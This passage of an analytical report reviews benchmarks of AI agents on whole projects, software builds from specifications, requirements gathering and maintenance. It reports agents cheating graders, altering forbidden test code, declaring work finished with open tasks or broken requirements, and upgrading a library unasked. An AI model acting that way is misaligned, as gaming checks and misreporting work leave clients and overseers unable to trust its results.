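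It is unclear how much of the rise comes from these conditions. More time and software probably did little by themselves, because Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored under 4%. The model clearly matters, since the three models in the July test scored from 6.3% to 15.8% under nearly the same conditions. (Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens also cost more.) Testing an older model such as Opus 4.6 under the July conditions would better separate the effect of the model from that of the conditions, but the Center for AI Safety tested only newer ones.

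The conditions may have changed again for the 41.3% score, so the model alone may not explain the gain over Opus 5.5. The score could also go higher, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort, while the comparison models ran at their highest available settings.

### Work that the index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that one person could finish alone and that an evaluator could judge on the spot, in a web browser. This ruled out a lot of ordinary freelance work:

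- Work that involves contact with clients, such as tutoring, or that needs a team.
- Work whose results take time to appear. Nobody can tell on the day of delivery whether search-engine optimisation has brought a shop more visitors.
- Back-end development, meaning the server side of software that users never see, as well as desktop and mobile apps.
- Testing or working on a client's live systems.
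- Physical work, such as photography at a particular place.

Most of these exclusions probably raise the automation rate, because they remove jobs that require access, patience or conversation. Excluding content writing lowers it. Mazeika and colleagues left out that category because AI could already do many such projects, and including them would have revealed little.

The remaining projects lean heavily towards images, video, sound and 3D models, which AI models have handled less well than text. The index also includes websites, browser games, dashboards and data extraction, but none of its 23 categories is logistics. A single average over all 240 projects doesn't show how often agents complete each type, and an agent could be far better at dashboards than at animation.

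A more serious limit for measuring whole projects is that each brief is known to be sufficient. The freelancer who had already done the job supplied the brief and the files. Mazeika and colleagues asked the freelancers for anything missing and kept only projects that needed no further information. The agents' instructions included the sentence "Do not ask any questions."

Real clients often leave out important details or change their minds, and a freelancer finds this out by talking to them. In the index, someone had already settled the requirements before the agent began. The index also excludes later work, such as installing the website, training the client's staff and fixing what breaks in the following month.

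The lack of conversation also puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect, since a human freelancer who delivers a ring with crude prongs can usually fix them after the client complains. Some of the work that evaluators rejected might have passed after one round of comments. But those comments would be human interventions, so the agents would have done a smaller share of the work unassisted.

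### Projects with stages and feedback

For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 professionals to rebuild 11 real projects that had originally lasted weeks or months. The projects include a financial review of a manufacturer before an investment, an audit of IT controls, legal agreements for an online platform and a drug-safety report. Each project has 6 to 21 subtasks, for a total of 150. About 64% of the input files arrive after the work has started.

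One of the projects is the refinancing of a digital infrastructure business. The agent first examines the firm's earnings, permits, equipment and taxes. It uses these findings to propose financing terms, puts the terms into a financial model, and prepares documents for lenders. Simulated lenders then send questions based on the agent's own documents, so two agents can get different questions. At the end, the agent delivers six files for the signing. The agent works from its own earlier files and nobody replaces faulty ones, so a debt figure it gets wrong at the start can carry through to the loan documents.

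An AI judge scores each subtask, then scores the final package on the quality of its files, their consistency with one another, and whether the package meets the client's requirements. Some serious faults set the final score to zero.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for final packages, 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. Each scored at least 75 on 4 of the 11 projects. The other five systems did so only twice in 55 combined attempts. None of the 77 packages reached 90, the score Liu and colleagues require to pass a subtask. The best score on the refinancing project was 42.

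These scores include partial credit, so a client might not accept a package that scores 75 points. The package could have lost the other 25 points for untidy formatting or for a wrong payment schedule.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on the gap between subtask and final-package scores. Every system scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on its final packages than on its subtasks, and they conclude that skill at single tasks doesn't simply add up to a delivered project. The conclusion is plausible, but the gap is weak evidence for it because the two scores use different criteria. Only 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria carry over to the final package. The extra checks on the package as a whole don't seem to explain the gap, since the systems' averages ranged from 51 to 73 for agreement between files and from 56 to 74 for acceptance of the package, but only from 38 to 66 for the quality of individual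 files.

The errors that Liu and colleagues found in the files are more convincing. In the financial review, new feedback corrected a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent built on GLM 5.2 wrote the correct amount in its change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculations. In an interior-design project, the client replaced a dressing table with a chest of drawers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded the request, but its final list of decisions still included the dressing table. In the audit, all seven systems directly addressed the reviewer's comments, but only four made the required changes to the other files. A project manager would recognise these mistakes, but a test that supplies everything at the start would miss them.

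Agents can also repair their own mistakes. In an investigation of suspicious payments, Opus 5 did not submit a required workbook and scored zero on that subtask. During the next subtask, it found the file missing and rebuilt it with 3,327 transactions. Its final package scored 84, the highest for that project.

The benchmark has only eleven projects, and each system attempted each project once. The AI judge matched human experts on 93% of 478 decisions, but Liu and colleagues compared them for only one of the seven systems and on three projects. They also didn't test Fable 5.2, so the results probably understate what the best agents could do by late 2026. But the benchmark also makes the work easier than a real project, because Liu and colleagues divided each project into subtasks and told the agent what to produce in each. A human project leader would otherwise have to do that planning.

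### High scores on single tasks

Other well-known benchmarks of professional work test shorter, separate tasks, and some of their scores have been much higher. GDPval, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional about seven hours on average, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts compare the agent's output with a professional's. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take about two hours. An AI judge marks the answers against a rubric.

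In February 2026, Brand and Burnham listed the best scores on all three benchmarks. The best model matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval tasks, the best agent on APEX-Agents passed 30% of tasks, and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 4% of freelance projects. The GDPval score alone could have led readers to overestimate how ready agents were to take over most office work.

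Part of the difference comes from the type of work rather than its completeness. GDPval tasks mostly end in text or Office files, while Remote Labor Index projects often end in video or 3D models. An agent that writes a good report may be unable to produce an animation of earbuds, so a low score on the index doesn't prove that agents fail at every kind of long project.

Brand and Burnham doubt that top scores would mean agents can do whole jobs, partly because the tasks are so self-contained. In GDPval and the index, the agent gets all the information it needs and nothing irrelevant. APEX-Agents adds clutter, such as duplicate files and documents about other clients, but its instructions are still complete. None of the three requires the agent to take account of a firm's policies, its strategy or what a colleague promised a customer.

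This argument is stronger against claims about jobs than against claims about projects. Freelancers often design logos from a short brief, with little knowledge of the client's business, so a self-contained test of that work is fairly realistic. Such a test is much less realistic for work on a company's internal software or supply chain, because much of the necessary knowledge is in other systems and other people's heads.

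Agents scored lower on Agents' Last Exam, a newer benchmark of expert-designed tasks. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, the leading agent passed 24.0% of the tasks in June 2026 but averaged 42.8% with partial credit. Most agents passed none of the tasks in the hardest group.

Progress on one of these benchmarks also doesn't guarantee progress on another. Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 kept a lead on GDPval-AA, an outside version of GDPval with an AI judge. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

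## Can agents build a software product from a written specification?

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton published in 2024, covers only single fixes to existing code. By June 2026 the two best models had scored 95.0% and 93.9% on its Verified version, according to Digital Applied (2026), and a gap that small doesn't show which is better.

In newer benchmarks, the agent gets a written specification and an empty or nearly empty folder, and has to design, write and test a whole program. In 2026 the best agents often succeeded when a published standard or an existing program defined exactly what the software should do. They completed larger systems much less often, and the business applications they built frequently failed at the main thing a customer would buy them for.

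### From an empty folder to a verdict

In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) had agents build working copies of well-known business applications, including Calendly, which lets people publish their free hours so that others can book a meeting.

The agent starts in an empty workspace on a Linux machine with one document. The document names the product and describes its API in detail (the requests other programs can send to the application and the replies they should get). It also specifies practical matters, such as how to start the application and which data it must store permanently. The agent chooses the architecture and works without help.

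Half of the grade comes from automatic tests (39 to 187 per product) that send requests to the finished application and check the replies. The other half comes from another AI agent, which opens the application in a browser and clicks and types its way through a list of things a user should be able to do. The agent that builds the application sees neither the tests nor the list. The tasks are known to be possible because experts wrote a solution for each product, which had to score 100% in three separate gradings before the task went into the benchmark.

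Each product has one deliberately hard feature. For Calendly, that feature is scheduling, which means offering the right free slots across time zones and clock changes without double-booking anyone. Eight models each built the application three times. In 16 of the 24 builds, two people could book the same slot. In 18, the application offered a meeting during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. The builds passed 84% of the tests of basic functions but only 33% of the scheduling tests.

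### Twelve business applications

The full set has 12 tasks, including copies of Shopify, Notion, HubSpot and Google Docs. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, at 74%, followed by GPT-5.5 (73%), Grok 4.5 (67%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (65%). The other four models scored between 27% and 42%. All eight ran in the same general-purpose scaffold, so some might do better in their developers' own scaffolds.

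These scores include partial credit, so even GPT-5.6 Sol may not have finished a single product. A failed check can mean a serious bug. For example, in 22 of 24 builds of the Shopify copy, two customers who checked out at the same moment could both buy the last unit in stock.

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models build standard features reliably but struggle with the feature that defines each product. The averages by type of test support this. The builds passed 79% of login tests, 50% of tests with simultaneous requests, 43% of tests involving time, and 32% of the checks in the browser. The chart they use to support their conclusion is weaker evidence, because it compares the models' best and worst groups of tests for each product, and almost any uneven set of results would show a gap.

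### Larger systems, graded all or nothing

The applications extend an earlier benchmark, *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which has 20 tasks that would each take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, in another programming language and pass about 3,600 tests. Others are to build a C compiler, copy the chat program Slack, and speed up a calculation used in predicting protein structures.

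An attempt succeeds only if it passes the task's full set of hidden checks. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for 1,300 attempts in total. As of June 2026, no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The strongest models included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which scored 65% and 73% on the business applications two months later. Much of the difference between the two sets of scores probably comes from the scoring rule, but the tasks differ too, since only five of the original 20 are copies of products.

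The agents had between two and ten hours per task, and nobody told them the limit. Some might have succeeded with more time. But longer work was not a sign of better work: within each task, the fifth of attempts that processed the most text succeeded 8.3% of the time, and the fifth that processed the least succeeded 11.3% of the time. (This doesn't show that extra work does harm, because an attempt that is going badly also tends to drag on.)

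### Programs with an exact specification

Agents do much better when the specification is a technical standard. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-AGI*, gave agents the official documents for 22 kinds of software, such as a reader for the YAML configuration format, a decoder for zip files and a parser for the C language. Each needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code, which they estimate would take an experienced developer weeks or months. The agents had to write in MoonBit, a new language with little public code to copy from. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. These are the results from February 2026:

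| Model | Easy (6 tasks) | Medium (8) | Hard (8) | Total (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

GPT-5.3-Codex took an average of 1.7 hours on the hard tasks. Some attempts narrowly failed, and others failed completely. Opus 4.6 passed 344 of 345 tests for the YAML reader, and many clients would never notice the missing case. For the part of a Python system that reads source code, Opus 4.6 wrote nearly 17,000 lines and passed none of the 653 tests.

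A working program can serve as an even more exact specification. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, the agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its code. It can run the original any number of times, on any input, and see the output. The new version must produce exactly the same output on every test, including hidden ones. Epoch AI grades it on a separate machine that doesn't have the original, so the agent can't submit a program that simply calls the original.

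Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% at the launch in June 2026, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The 19-day run cost $2,600 and had no human intervention. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same work.

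Epoch AI describes gotree as solved in its main text, but according to a footnote, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's own rule. The remaining test covered a rarely used command for editing dates, so the footnote's description of the result as "near-perfect" seems fair. Contamination is a larger worry because the original programs are open source. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, so memorisation can't explain all the results, but it may still have raised the scores.

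All of these results predate the strongest models of late 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index of software benchmarks. Nobody can convert these index scores into a number of finished programs. Scores for building software from scratch have probably also risen since the summer, given how much Fable 5.2 improved on earlier Remote Labor Index results in November.

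### Missing features and broken code

An agent fails at planning when its plan omits something the specification requires or uses a design that cannot work well. It can also plan correctly but make a mistake in the code. The distinction matters to a firm because a person could prevent many planning failures by reviewing a short plan, while finding coding mistakes takes detailed testing.

The clearest evidence for planning comes from *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, E2EDevBench, consists of 50 recent Python packages. The agent gets only a requirements document and a workspace. It chooses its program's structure, so the original tests usually don't fit, and a separate agent adapts them without changing the program. A language model then checks each requirement three times, and a requirement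 counts only if the model marks it as implemented all three times.

In November 2025, the best agents met about half of the requirements. Zeng and colleagues found that the agents fell short mainly because they left requirements out and did not check their work well enough to notice, rather than because they wrote wrong code. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers divided the job between agents, which fits the view that planning was the weak point. The models are now a year old, so these findings may not hold for current ones.

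In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found failures of both kinds. They took 20 projects from a website where computer science students submit coursework, mostly in C++. Agents submitted their programs to the same site, which compiled and tested them, then reported a verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Passing tests counted for 80% of the score and following the project's rules for 20%. In February 2026 the best combination, Codex with GPT-5, averaged 77.85 out of 100.

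In this benchmark, the site accepted 27.38% of all submissions. This is not the share of projects the agents completed, because they could submit between 2 and 18 times per project. A project accepted on the fourth try counts as three rejected submissions and one accepted. Students also found the task hard, averaging 36 out of 100 per submission on one of the projects, a bookstore management system.

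Some errors were omissions. In a train ticket system, every agent built the user accounts and the train search but left out the seats. Other errors were poor choices of method. For a programming contest's scoreboard, agents re-sorted all the teams each time one result was revealed, instead of moving only the teams whose rank had changed, so the program gave correct answers but ran too slowly. Some errors were ordinary coding mistakes, such as a bookstore search in which the keyword "math" also found "mathematics", or an interpreter that did not release memory after an error.

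The verdicts don't separate these causes. "Wrong answer", which covers 42% of submissions, applies equally to the missing seats and the faulty search. Desai and colleagues have a similar problem. They had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed attempts at ten of their tasks:

| Main reason for failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The code does not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat the grader | 15.4% |
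| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

Code that doesn't work may result from a bad plan, so the first row doesn't measure coding skill alone. They also found some weakness in testing in 99.6% of the failures, which seems to conflict with the last row. But a label this broad explains little, because the agent would have found almost any defect if it had tested for it.

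Specific cases show that weak self-testing is a problem. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a program for tracking customers and sales, passed about 85% of the automatic tests but only about 14% of the checks in the browser. The functions existed, but users couldn't reach them through the interface. Anyone who had tried to use the application would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes made the opposite mistake, building screens that seemed to work but left the underlying data wrong or unchanged.

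Cheating is a different kind of failure because the agent delivers something designed to look finished. Desai and colleagues found it in 10.2% of all 1,300 attempts, and none of the cheating they identified earned credit. The rate varied widely by model, with 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The true rates may be higher, because the audit could catch only cheating that left traces.

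As programs grow, agents also have to keep track of what they have already written. On SWE-AGI's hard tasks, agents spent between 41% and 65% of their recorded actions reading code. Zhang and colleagues call reading code the main bottleneck. The figures don't really establish that, since GPT-5.3-Codex, the most successful model, spent the smallest share of its actions on reading, and Opus 4.5, the least successful, spent nearly as little.

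### What the agent gets for free

In every one of these benchmarks, someone has already decided what the software should do. Most also supply further help that a developer on a real project might not get:

| Benchmark | Help beyond the written specification |
|---|---|
| E2EDevBench | None, apart from a prepared workspace |
| ProjDevBench | Part of the code for most projects, and a verdict after each submission |
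| SWE-AGI | A fixed outline of the program's interfaces, a tenth of the tests, and a pass or fail after each submission |
| SWE-Marathon | Visible tests for most tasks |
| SWE-Marathon-Ext | The name of a well-known product to copy |
| MirrorCode | The original program to run, and about two-thirds of the tests |

ProjDevBench's averages imply that only 5 of its 20 projects start with no code. Agents can score much lower on these projects. GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71 on the tests when it had code to complete and 37 when it started from nothing. Codex with GPT-5 fell only from 79 to 69.

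These tests also leave out many of the difficulties of real projects. The new program doesn't have to read an old database or fit around another team's unfinished changes. No colleague disagrees with the design, and nobody uses the software after grading. An agent can therefore pass with code that would be very hard to extend. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark from November, is designed to expose this by giving the agent a series of large requests, each building on the code it wrote for the previous one. Of the benchmark's 69 tasks, 34 start from scratch.

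Some of the test conditions are harsher than those of ordinary work. MirrorCode forbids using existing libraries and looking things up online, both of which a developer rebuilding gotree for a client could do. Few clients would require every error message to match the original character for character, and MoonBit would be an unusual choice for a commercial YAML reader. A score on these tests could therefore understate what the same agent would deliver in a familiar language with normal tools.

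### Work that does arrive with a specification

Giving agents a complete specification is arguably realistic, because a large share of paid programming starts from one. Companies pay developers to move old software to a new language, support a published file format, or make a product compatible with another company's. Desai and colleagues cite an account by the internet company Cloudflare of using AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, in one week. Rebuilding Next.js is also one of the 20 tasks Desai and colleagues use.

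This reply is right about that kind of work. If a client wants a decoder for a standard format, the standard is the specification, and GPT-5.3-Codex's 19 out of 22 is close to a direct measure of full completion. The client can also check the result easily, by running the old and new programs on the same inputs or using the standard's own test cases. But none of these benchmarks measures what share of programming is like this, so the reply can't support a claim about software projects in general.

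It is weaker for business applications, because they rarely come with a written specification. Experts had to write the specification, a complete working solution and two sets of tests for the Calendly task. A client who wanted a new booking system would not need the solution in advance, but would still need a specification precise enough to build from and a way to catch errors, such as double bookings, before customers used the system.

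## Can agents gather requirements, maintain code and run systems?

A software project includes finding out what the software should do before anyone writes a specification, and keeping it working after the first version is in use. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites older research that puts maintenance at 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost.

Agents can do parts of this work but rarely finish it. In benchmarks from November 2026, the best agent completed 8 of 101 assignments in which it had to find out the requirements itself. On long series of changes to the same code, the best agent got every change right in 18.5% of its attempts. The main benchmarks don't test whether agents can release software to live users.

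### Finding out what the company wants

*SWE-CoWork* (2026), a benchmark from the company TokenWave AI, puts a coding agent in a simulated software firm with 26 colleagues. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real open-source repositories, across 11 programming languages. The agent starts with the code and a handover note of about 200 words, which leaves out much of what the finished software must do. It has to learn the rest by questioning its colleagues and searching a project board, documents, old chats and past code changes. On average, six colleagues hold the decisive requirements for an assignment, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026).

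The language model GPT-5.6 Terra plays all the colleagues. Each has a job and knows only some of the facts. A colleague may answer a question, send the agent to someone else or ask it to wait. Antipov (2026), in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач*, reports that some of the documents describe decisions the team later rejected, and others contradict the developers' chats.

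The agent has eight hours to settle the requirements, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average. Hidden tests check whether the new behaviour is correct and the old features still work. The agent completes the assignment only if it passes all of them.

| Model | New-behaviour tests passed | Assignments completed |
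|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues almost no messages and gathered just under 2% of the requirements they held.

By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were no longer the strongest agents. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the simulated workdays in *ORGWorld* (2026), which also has simulated colleagues, so it might do better on these assignments too.

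### Supplying every requirement at the start

TokenWave AI reran GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving with a complete list of requirements from the start. If the agents had failed mainly because they didn't know what the firm wanted, they should now have completed most of the assignments.

With everything in writing, both models passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests for new behaviour, which brought GPT-6 Astra to nearly 79%. But a single failed test leaves an assignment incomplete, and neither model completed more assignments than before. Missing information therefore does not explain most of the failures, at least for these two models, although with only 101 assignments the experiment could have missed a real improvement of a few points.

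TokenWave AI also examined in detail how Opus 5.5 worked, and found that it lost requirements at several points:

- It put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases.
- Of the failed tests that TokenWave AI could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent already knew about.
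- In 49 runs it stopped while part of the assignment was still open. Antipov describes a project that it declared finished although its own notes listed eight unresolved tasks.
- It reported 826 requirements as finished, and 255 of these (31%) failed their tests.

(GPT-6 Astra classified the behaviour behind some of these figures, so the exact numbers may be off.)

The last figure largely explains why so few assignments were complete. The 826 requirements amount to about eight per assignment. If each had an independent 69% chance of being right, all eight would be right about 5% of the time, which is close to the 7% of assignments that Opus 5.5 completed. The calculation unrealistically assumes independence and ignores requirements that the agent never reported, but it shows how an error rate that looks tolerable for one requirement can leave almost no finished projects.

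The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of many requirements until each has been shown to work. Better questions and a fuller specification would help, but someone would still have to check the result. Relying on the handover note wouldn't save that person much time, because 31% of the "finished" requirements are broken and the note doesn't show which. The tests may be unreliable too, because agents altered or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests.

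### How realistic are the simulated colleagues?

Cornelißen points out that TokenWave AI did not examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. They probably would, and the differences could raise or lower the scores.

The simulation makes some parts of the job easier. Every requirement is already written in a document or known to a simulated colleague, because the benchmark needs fixed tests. Real clients often work out what they want only when they see a first version. Real colleagues also go on holiday or forget what they agreed to.

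But real colleagues also give help that simulated ones may not. Someone who has promised an answer might send it later without a reminder, and a team leader would probably ask about a feature that nobody had mentioned all day. If an agent's colleagues speak only when it writes to them, it has to remember these things itself.

The designers of a benchmark also choose how helpful the simulated colleagues are. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) includes a "busy colleague" script for the model that plays the user. The script tells the model to keep its replies short, to answer only one topic when the agent asks about several, and to leave technical choices to the agent with phrases such as "your call". A more generous script would probably raise the scores. Another limitation is that TokenWave AI uses one model for all 26 colleagues, so they may share habits that 26 people would not.

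No single script would suit every workplace. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) analyses 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. Only a third had three or more user messages. In these, the engineers switched between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and requesting changes, and the pattern differed markedly from those in three other public collections. More realistic conversation may not change the success rate much, though. When the researchers split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into several steps, the agents cost about twice as much to run, but the number of tasks they solved showed no stable change.

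One useful check on a simulated job is to have people take the agent's role, as professionals did in a study for *CoworkerBench* (2026). This can show whether a competent person could do the job under the same conditions, but not whether real colleagues would behave like the simulated ones. Testing that would require agents to do the same assignments with real staff.

The 64% figure in *SWE-CoWork* depends heavily on how realistic the colleagues are, because more talkative ones might have volunteered some of the missing requirements. Realism matters much less to the finding that GPT-6 Astra completed only eight assignments even when given all the requirements, because it no longer needed its colleagues to learn what to build.

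### Keeping software working as it changes

*Multi-step SWE* has 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps, in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it release by release to version 5.5. In another, it moves an old web application, CityVoice, from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to version 8.1. The agent has two to four hours for each step. Hidden tests check the new requirements and usually the earlier behaviour. The agent solves a chain only if it passes every step.

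Klavis AI, the company that developed the benchmark, had nine models attempt each chain four times:

| Model | Steps passed | Chains solved, per attempt | Chains solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |

The gap between the top two is well within the margin of error. Of the 69 chains, 38 were not solved by any model, including 16 of the 20 in which the agent updates its own program through successive versions of a standard.

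The agents rarely ran out of time, and only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway. Many agents had tested their code only against their own reading of the specification. For example, Fable 5.1's program for laying out web pages passed every visible test but got the sizes of some elements wrong. Only 2 visible tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden ones.

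Successful runs more often used an independent check. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the application answered two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed it.

### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

In *Multi-step SWE*, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Accumulated mistakes could explain this gap, but so could differences in difficulty between chains. An agent that fails the third step of a difficult chain might also have failed the fourth if it had started from perfect code.

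Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two explanations by running each later task twice with the same agent and tests. In one run the agent started from code that human developers had changed, and in the other from code it had changed itself in earlier tasks. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass.

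Mistakes carry over, but the effect is much smaller than the gap between 70.2% and 14.1%. The mistakes also tend to be permanent, because the agents hardly ever repaired old faults while doing new work. Two-thirds of the starting points that agents had built themselves already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9% of tasks that began from this failing code ended with all the accumulated tests passing.

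*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) attributes the problem to mistakes that agents don't notice rather than to badly structured code. Its ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but 51% of requests given in chains of 20. Once someone had checked the agents' code, it was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. The agents were bad at checking it themselves. When asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

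Telling the agent that a request had failed and giving it one chance to repair the work raised completion from 51% to 59%. That recovers only 8 of the 44 points lost, so unnoticed mistakes may not fully explain the loss. But one attempt probably leaves many mistakes in place, and a firm with good tests could allow several attempts.

### Adding features without breaking old ones

The same pattern shows up when researchers replay the history of real projects. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to group past changes to seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each with one development goal. Agents then had to work through the milestones, taking each one after those it depended on.

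Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 38.03%. This score gives partial credit for new features and deducts marks for breaking existing ones. On the stricter measure of fully completed milestones, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 13.37%. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but broke old ones faster than they could fix them, and eventually development stalled. Deng and colleagues contrast the 38% with scores above 80% on isolated tasks. Pan and colleagues' paired runs are better evidence than this contrast of how much an agent's own history hurts its performance, because they hold the task constant. The models that Deng and colleagues tested date from early 2026, so current agents may score much higher.

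SWE-CI covers longer periods. In each of its 100 tasks, drawn from 68 Python projects, two agents start from an old version of a project and try to reach a later one, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes ahead. They work in up to 20 rounds. The "architect" sees which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements, and the "programmer" implements them.

Chen, Xu and colleagues wanted to reward code that stays easy to change, so they score the whole sequence of versions. Let n(c) be the number of tests that version c passes, c₀ the starting version and c\* the developers' later version. The progress of version c is

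a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c\*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) otherwise

If the old version passes 100 tests and the developers' later one passes 150, an agent that reaches 130 has made progress of 0.6. If it breaks things and falls to 90, its progress is −0.1. The final score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

A weight γ above 1 makes later rounds count more. Suppose one agent's progress over three rounds is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and another's is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1, both score 0.6. With γ = 2, the first scores 0.51 and the second 0.69.

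In March 2026, most of the 20 models fully reached the later version in fewer than half of the tasks. Most also got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided breaking such tests in more than half of the tasks.

These results are hard to apply to ordinary maintenance. The architect agent works from the tests for a future version of the code, a great help that it wouldn't have in a real project. But the instructions forbid both agents to run tests, so the programmer agent can't catch breakages as a human programmer would. Some breakages may come from this rule rather than a lack of skill.

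Tests can also pass when the requested maintenance hasn't been done. An agent asked to move software to newer technology can keep all the tests passing by copying the old implementation. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether the migration took place before it tests how the software behaves.

### Changes across several repositories

A company's software is usually split into several repositories, and one change may affect more than one of them. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) collects 171 real cases of this, most of which involve two repositories. In one case, a login service called oauth2-proxy merged several cookies into a single header, and logins failed. The fix required changing both oauth2-proxy, to keep the cookies in a list, and another program, Higress, to pass on each cookie separately.

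To make sure that every case needs changes in each repository, Chen, Shi and colleagues ran the tests on all combinations of old and new versions, which means four combinations for two repositories and 2ᴺ for N. They kept a case only if the tests failed on every combination except the one with all the repositories changed.

Chen, Shi and colleagues tested five models and counted a case as solved only if the agent passed all the tests. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.5% of the cases, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 52.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 50.3%. The researchers did not test flagship models such as Fable 5.2, so the best available agent could probably solve more.

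They found that inconsistency between repositories was the most common type of failure, at 44.2%. But another of their experiments suggests that coordination isn't the main obstacle, because most of the difficulty seems to remain when there is only one repository to change. When they split the two-repository cases so that the agent had to change only one side, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose by just six points, from 58.5% to 64.6%. If success on each side were independent, an agent with a 64.6% success rate per side would get both right 42% of the time, well below the 58.5% it achieved.

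Each case also came with a written description of the required behaviour, and the agent could edit all the repositories freely. In a company, different teams may own the repositories, and an agent would then have to persuade another team to accept its change.

### Building and monitoring

DevOps is the combined work of developing, releasing and running software. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DEVOPS-GYM*, tested agents on four parts of it, using more than 30 projects written in Java and Go. As of January 2026, the best agent had these success rates:

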